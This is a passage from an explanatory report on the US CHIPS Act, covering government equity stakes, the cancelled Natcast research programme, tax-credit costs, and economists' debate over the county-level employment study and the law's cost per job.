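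The other three awards came from the research fund. Commerce has also signed nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion, and says they will include equity. In July 2026 it announced letters of intent worth $874 million. Four more letters followed in October, worth up to $389 million, with the largest share for the fusion company Helion. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) gives no equity terms for these four. But under Commerce's general call for research proposals, issued in September 2025, applicants may have to provide shares, warrants, royalties or licences to their inventions.

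### The debate over government equity

The simplest argument for taking equity is that taxpayers share in the gains when a company they have supported does well. Commerce used upside sharing for a different purpose, to get realistic profit forecasts from applicants. Equity may also discourage rent seeking, in this case lobbying for public money that a company does not need. A profitable chipmaker has much less reason to apply for a grant if it must give up shares of equal value in return.

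The same feature weakens equity as a subsidy. Commerce sized the original grants to make American fabs worth building. A company that sells the government $1 billion of shares for $1 billion has more cash, but its fab is no more profitable. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth exactly as much as its direct funding. Such a deal can still help a young company that cannot raise enough from private investors. It does little for a large company that could sell shares on the market but finds an American fab too expensive. Intel told its shareholders that, with its grants converted into share purchases, the money would no longer lower its operating costs.

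The economists Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen propose loans with warrants instead. For example, the government could lend a company $1 billion and receive warrants to buy its shares at $20. The company would repay the loan in any case, and if the shares rose to $60, the government would also gain $40 on each share. If they stayed below $20, the warrants would expire unused. USA Rare Earth's loan has this structure, but Commerce can use its Intel warrant only if the company gives up control of its foundry, however well the business does.

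The government's Intel shares gain value if the company's profits rise, whether or not the Ohio fabs ever open, whereas the old contract tied payment to milestones. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises the government for abandoning its existing oversight and then promising to vote with management. In a letter to Lutnick on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator likewise complained that Intel had received billions with "no meaningful strings attached". The senator's complaint goes too far, since the China guardrails and the buyback restriction survived, though the main commitments to build did not.

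Other critics worry that the government has too much influence. Commerce can delay a company's grants, while other parts of the administration set tariffs, control the company's exports and buy its chips. A board may therefore agree to terms that it would reject from a private investor. Shapiro's remarks to Intel support this concern, even if a court finds the deal lawful. Officials may also be tempted to favour a chipmaker that the government partly owns over its competitors.

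The doubts about legal authority extend beyond Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* counts about 30 government deals with companies, many of them outside the CHIPS programme, and describes the lawsuit as welcome because Congress has done so little to challenge the deals. A ruling on Intel would not settle whether all of them are legal, since agencies made them under different laws.

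### The cancelled research programme

Commerce interpreted its legal powers much more strictly in its research programme. In August 2025, the month of the Intel deal, it cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress had required Commerce to set up the centre as a partnership between government and industry for advanced research, prototyping and training.

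Natcast had registered 200 companies and universities as members. It had awarded $825 million for a facility in New York where members could use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. It had also chosen partners for a prototyping plant in Arizona, where researchers could test designs before a manufacturer committed to full production. Individual companies, especially young ones, often cannot afford such equipment.

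Commerce told Natcast that it had consulted the Justice Department and concluded that Natcast's creation broke federal law and that their agreement was therefore void. The dispute concerned the Government Corporation Control Act, which requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before setting up a corporation to act on its behalf. Paisner similarly argues that Commerce acted without authority from Congress in the Intel case. Intel differs from Natcast in that it is an independent company in which the government holds a minority stake.

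Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for leases and other closing costs. GAO estimates that the change also wasted at least two years of planning.

Two smaller cancellations bring the total cancelled to about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research fund. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute that would have built digital twins, computer models that use live factory data to test and improve production. Officials said the institute did not fit the administration's priorities and this time raised no legal objection. In April 2026 Commerce ended one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging, which connects several chips so that they work together faster. In July it was still deciding what to do with the other two. One of those recipients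 had kept meeting milestones for months without payment before it stopped work in February.

By the time of GAO's audit, Commerce had spent only $506.8 million of the research fund, about 5%. More than two-thirds of this went to projects inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce. That work, mainly on measurement and standards, survived the cuts, and 64 of its 65 projects were still running in May 2026.

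Commerce published a new charter for the technology centre in April 2026 and plans to run it directly. A month later, officials had not discussed it with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. Commerce has used research money for the awards to xLight, SandboxAQ and I-Pulse. GAO could not establish how, if at all, these awards fit the research programmes that Congress required, though they may produce useful technology and a financial return. Funding separate companies is a poor substitute for shared equipment that many firms and universities can use.

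In August 2026, GAO recommended that Commerce produce detailed plans and timetables for the technology centre and for re-establishing the industry advisory committee, which had lapsed in November 2025. It also recommended that Commerce either decide promptly whether to proceed with the two remaining packaging awards or plan another way to meet the law's requirements. Commerce accepted all three recommendations, which GAO wants it to carry out by August 2027.

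## What economists have found about jobs, costs and effectiveness

Job creation was a main selling point of the CHIPS Act, as Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen point out in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025). They cite a May 2021 forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, that the industry would gain 42,000 jobs. By December 2024 the association, whose members receive the subsidies, was crediting the law with $450 billion of private investment, more than 50,000 manufacturing jobs and 80,000 construction jobs (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). Most of the new fabs had not yet opened, so many of these jobs were probably still only planned.

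In *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*, a briefing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hufbauer and Hogan (2025) expected about 93,000 construction jobs while the fabs were being built and 43,000 permanent jobs afterwards, according to the Associated Press article *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production*. Each job would cost taxpayers about $185,000 a year, twice the average salary in the American chip industry.

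Hufbauer and Hogan put the total subsidy at close to $200 billion, or about $4.6 million for each permanent job. That comes to roughly $185,000 per job per year if the jobs last 25 years, or about $460,000 if the fabs close after ten.

### What the tax credit costs

Hufbauer and Hogan's total is several times the $39 billion manufacturing fund because it includes the investment tax credit. If all $450 billion of spending that the industry had counted by December 2024 qualified, the credit would cost $112.5 billion at the original 25% rate and $157.5 billion at 35%. The credit's actual cost for those projects will be lower because some of the spending does not qualify and some of the property entered service before the rate rose.

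The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected much less. It calculated that raising the rate to 35% would cost $14.9 billion by 2034, peaking at about $3.6 billion in 2028. The increase adds 10 cents of credit per dollar of qualifying property, so this estimate implies that about $149 billion of property will enter service at the higher rate. The full 35% credit on that property would cost about $52 billion, already more than the manufacturing fund.

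TSMC and Micron have announced plans to invest about $365 billion in the United States. If half of that qualified and entered service between 2026 and 2034, the two companies would exceed the committee's implied total for the whole industry. The deadline for starting construction, at the end of 2026, is the main limit on the cost because it excludes the later fabs in both plans. An extension would therefore cost much more than the committee's figure suggests.

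### The county employment study

Erten and colleagues tried to measure the jobs that the law had already created. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places affected by a policy with the change in similar, unaffected places. For example, if chip employment rose by 120 jobs in the average affected county and by 10 in the average comparison county, the estimated effect of the policy would be the difference, 110 jobs per affected county. This estimate is correct only if employment in both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

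The economists first compared counties that had any kind of chip facility with counties that had at least 100 high-tech workers but no chip facility. Then, among counties with chip facilities, they compared those that had a fab with those that had only other operations, such as design or research. Most of the award money was meant for fabs, so the fab counties should have gained more.

The economists' employment figures covered early 2015 to early 2025 and came from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles mainly from unemployment insurance records. In their preferred version of the analysis, they gave more weight to comparison counties whose earlier employment trends resembled those of the affected counties.

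| | Chip counties and other high-tech counties | Fab counties and chip counties without a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Comparison counties | 752 | 66 |
| Extra chip jobs per affected county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| National total | 16,390 | 14,940 |
| Approximate 95% range | 6,200 to 26,700 | 6,400 to 23,500 |
| Extra jobs in related industries, per county | 206 | 182 |
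| National total in related industries | 30,694 | 15,106 |

The national totals are the gain per county multiplied by the number of affected counties. This assumes that the affected counties did not take chip jobs from other counties, which is plausible because the others had few to lose. National employment in the industry rose by a similar number, about 18,000, from about 185,000 in the two years before mid-2021 to about 203,000 in the two years after President Biden signed the law.

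The jobs in related industries are less certain. Most are in construction, where both comparisons show a clear gain, but these jobs may end when the buildings are finished. For suppliers of parts and materials, one comparison shows a gain of 54 jobs per county and the other a loss of 48, which could be chance. Direct and indirect jobs together total between 30,000 and 45,000. An earlier version of the study estimated 42,465 to 54,385, according to *Study shows positive impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025) from Columbia's Center for Political Economy.

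Erten and colleagues found no clear effect on county GDP or total county employment. The average chip county had about 307,000 workers, so 110 extra jobs would raise total employment by less than 0.04%, which is too small a change to detect in the data even if every job were new.

In *Has the CHIPS Act created jobs?*, a podcast about the study by Eberly, Erten and colleagues (2025), Erten said that about two-thirds of the new jobs went to college graduates and about two-thirds to men. The comparison between fab counties and other chip counties suggests that wages rose by about 15%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

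### Why hiring began in 2021

Nearly all of the hiring took place between June 2021 and August 2022, before the law existed. Erten and colleagues argue that companies were hiring in anticipation of it. The wide Senate majority for USICA in June 2021 gave chipmakers good reason to expect some form of subsidy. Their share prices had already jumped relative to the market on 19 May, the day after Senator Schumer filed the bill.

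Some companies themselves linked their hiring to the expected CHIPS Act. In July 2021, GlobalFoundries announced a $1 billion expansion and about 1,000 jobs in Malta, New York, at a press conference with Schumer and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. In November, the chief executive of SkyWater, a Minnesota chipmaker, told investors he was confident that the act would become law. SkyWater added 100 jobs at about the same time. Both companies could hire quickly because they were expanding existing sites.

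Other economists were not convinced. In the discussion published with the study, Justin Wolfers said that many researchers would treat an effect that appears before the policy as a failed test, and he wanted a stricter statistical standard. Verhoogen said that he and his co-authors had first noticed the jump in employment and then checked share prices. Researchers who choose a starting date after looking at the data are more likely to mistake a coincidence for an effect. The study's results are similar when only the period after August 2022 is counted as post-policy, but that cannot show why employment rose.

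The main alternative explanation is the global chip shortage, which could have led both chipmakers to hire and Congress to pass the law. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, five or six months before hiring rose sharply. This argument is fairly weak, since companies need time to decide on an expansion and recruit for it. Erten and colleagues also point out that chip employment in Canada did not make the same jump.

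Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, one of two economists who wrote formal comments on the study, looked instead at Germany, whose industry is several times larger than Canada's. German employment was flat in 2019 and 2020, rose from spring 2021 through 2022 and fell in 2024, much as it did in the United States. This pattern appears only after he removes jumps that occurred when the German statistical office moved plants between industry categories. Neither his comment nor the study establishes for certain whether those jumps should be removed.

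Chodorow-Reich suggests that the shortage and the expected subsidies may both have been necessary. Chipmakers had to expand somewhere, and the subsidies may have led them to do it in the United States. The best evidence that the law had some effect comes from an additional test Erten described in the discussion, which compared counties whose facilities later received awards with chip counties whose facilities did not. Employment still rose more in the counties with awards, though by less than in the main results. A worldwide shortage should have helped both groups. However, Commerce may have picked companies that were already growing, which would produce the same result.

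### Problems with the comparison and the missing data

Chodorow-Reich also questioned how much the comparison counties contribute to the study's estimate. In 2015, the average high-tech county without a chip facility had about 3 chip workers, while the average chip county had 850. The second comparison is similar, with 54 chip workers in the average county without a fab and 1,483 in the average fab county. Chip employment in the comparison counties could hardly change, so subtracting that change makes little difference, and the study's main result is close to the simple average rise in the affected counties.

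To check whether the rise was unusual, Chodorow-Reich compared the chip industry with other high-tech industries nationwide. From mid-2021 through 2022, chip employment grew faster than he would have expected. His test supports the finding that something happened to the chip industry in particular, but it does not show whether the law or the shortage caused it.

The county data are also incomplete because the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds figures that might reveal information about a single company, which often happens in an industry with a few very large plants. In May 2021, more than 46,000 chip workers, about a quarter of the total, were in counties with withheld figures. Erten and colleagues counted these as zero in their main results, and their estimates grow when they leave those observations out. The study also leaves out new sites in counties that had no chip facility before.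 Both choices probably make the estimates too low.

### Whether the jobs lasted

Pinelopi Goldberg, who wrote the other formal comment, pointed out that the national gains had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025. The fall coincided with large layoffs at Intel, which received the biggest grant. Verhoogen attributes the decline partly to uncertainty after President Biden left the election race in July 2024, and says there may also have been an oversupply of chips. The study's figure of 15,000 to 16,000 jobs is an average over nearly four years, so it does not show how many people still have a job because of the law.

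John Haltiwanger found in business data through 2023 that much of the increase in chip employment came from fewer plant closures and fewer job cuts at plants that stayed open. He wondered whether the law was supporting businesses that would otherwise have failed. That would be a poor use of money if the aim were a more productive industry, although keeping an existing fab open can protect supply just as well as building a new one.

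Both commenters doubted that jobs were a good measure of the law's success. American employers were already short of workers in 2021 and 2022, so many of the new chip workers probably left other jobs. Goldberg would judge the law by whether the new fabs produce chips, what kind they produce, and at what cost. Erten and colleagues agree that a secure supply was the main aim, but argue that employment still matters for the budget because new workers pay taxes and may stop claiming unemployment benefits.

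### The cost per job

By January 2025 Commerce had awarded $30.7 billion in direct funding, or $1.9 million to $2.1 million for each chip job in the study's two national totals. This ratio is misleading because companies did the hiring before they received any awards. The payments also run until 2033 and will help pay for fabs whose permanent staff are not counted in the study.

Other omissions make the figure too low, since it excludes the tax credit and counts all of the jobs as if they had lasted. Chipmaking is also one of the most capital-intensive industries in the country, with expensive buildings and machines but relatively few workers. Any subsidy for fabs will therefore look expensive per job, even if it works as Congress intended.

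### How much investment the subsidies added

A better measure would be additionality, the part of an investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose companies invest $100 billion and receive a 35% tax credit, which costs the government $35 billion. That $35 billion produces $100 billion of new investment if companies would have invested nothing without the credit, but only $20 billion if they would have made 80% of the investment anyway.

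Opponents of the law argued in 2022 that it would subsidise profitable companies that did not need help. In 2024, after Intel announced layoffs, critics complained that the government had backed a struggling company, according to American Compass' *Chipping Away*. Neither objection is conclusive. A profitable chipmaker that can afford to build in Arizona may still choose Taiwan because it would earn more there.

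In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, Scissors (2025) calls the law "unambiguously successful" in boosting private investment. He notes that annual spending on building computer and electronics factories rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. Ordinary growth can't easily explain an increase that large, but Scissors does not estimate how much companies would have spent without the law, and the chip shortage and later the AI boom also gave them reasons to build.

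The timing of the projects is also weak evidence of whether companies would have built without subsidies. TSMC started its first Arizona fab before Congress passed the act, which suggests that it might have built there anyway. But if Erten and colleagues are right about anticipation, companies were already counting on subsidies in 2021. Samsung announced its Taylor fab that year, five months after the Senate vote. In December 2025, Erten expected the company-level data needed for a closer study to take about two more years.

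### American costs and the 20% goal

Commerce's awards give a rough idea of how much more attractive chipmakers found other countries. TSMC's grant covered about 10% of the cost of its original Arizona plan, and the tax credit could cover up to another 25%. If Commerce kept its promise to pay only what each project needed, TSMC required subsidies worth about a third of its costs to build there, but it needed less if Commerce overpaid.

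Part of the gap comes from construction. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts attribute longer building times in the United States partly to a shortage of workers who know how to build advanced factories. Fabs may also be short of workers once they open. The industry association projected that 67,000 of the new chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030, or 58% of them, would go unfilled. South Korea and Taiwan, meanwhile, offer their chipmakers generous tax credits.

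The Biden administration wanted the United States to make 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030, up from none in 2022. Hufbauer and Hogan thought the country might reach that target, but that it would need further subsidies, more skilled workers and more electricity.

Since then, TSMC has sped up its Arizona schedule, but the first fabs at Micron's New York site and Intel's Ohio site will open too late to contribute much by 2030. The standard for leading-edge chips also rises as technology improves, so TSMC's first Arizona fab may no longer count as leading-edge by then. Because the goal is a share of world output, American production has to grow faster than production in Taiwan and South Korea.

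### What secure supply is worth

Supply security works like insurance, so its value depends on how likely a disruption is and how much damage the new fabs would prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of losing access to Taiwanese chips, and the new fabs would reduce the resulting losses by $500 billion. The protection would then be worth $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion if the chance were 0.5%. People reasonably disagree about both the probability and the losses prevented, so economists who accept the same facts about the fabs can still disagree about whether the subsidies are worth it.

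Hufbauer and Hogan think there may be cheaper ways to get the same protection. The government could stockpile chips, or pay chip users and foreign producers to hold larger inventories in the United States. Either would help in a short interruption, such as the closure of a plant after an earthquake, but would be less useful if Taiwan stopped exporting for years. Many chips are also designed for a particular product, so officials would have to guess which ones to store.

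### Grants or tax credits

Erten and colleagues see several advantages in grants over tax credits. With grants, the government knows in advance how much it will spend and can publish who receives the money. The cost of tax credits is harder to predict. Early estimates put spending under the 2022 law that created clean-energy tax credits at about $369 billion, and later ones put it at $1.2 trillion or more. Grants also let officials favour the types of chip that the country lacks, while a tax credit mostly rewards whatever companies already find profitable to build.

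The economists add that tax credits are often of little use to new companies, which may owe no tax. The chip credit largely avoids this problem because companies can receive it as a payment.

The main weakness of grants is that officials have to judge each project, and taxpayers bear more of the cost if officials overestimate its prospects. Companies may also use political influence to win awards. A tax credit leaves less room for favouritism and avoids long negotiations, but it pays the same rate to companies that would have invested without it.

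### Whether social conditions slowed the programme

Commerce asked applicants for childcare and workforce plans, and critics blamed these conditions for the department's slow progress. Chodorow-Reich thinks the conditions probably contributed to the delays. Scissors dislikes the diversity provisions but says the social policies had only a minor effect on the programme.

The public record fits Scissors's view better. Companies mostly blamed their delays on late funding, labour shortages and weak demand. Social conditions may still have delayed the funding by giving applicants and officials more to negotiate. One applicant complained in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected", but officials also had to check finances, technology and security risks. Erten and colleagues say that the requirement to obtain state or local incentives, which Commerce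 treated partly as a sign of local support, did hold back some applicants.

Some economists defend the conditions attached to the subsidies, such as providing childcare, mainly as a political compromise. Some members of Congress cared most about dependence on Taiwan, while others did not want to subsidise companies that treated workers badly, and the law needed support from both groups. The economists admit that the conditions are inconsistent in principle, since there is no obvious reason to require childcare from chipmakers and not from other employers. The Congressional Research Service says that fewer criteria might speed up future awards but could weaken accountability.
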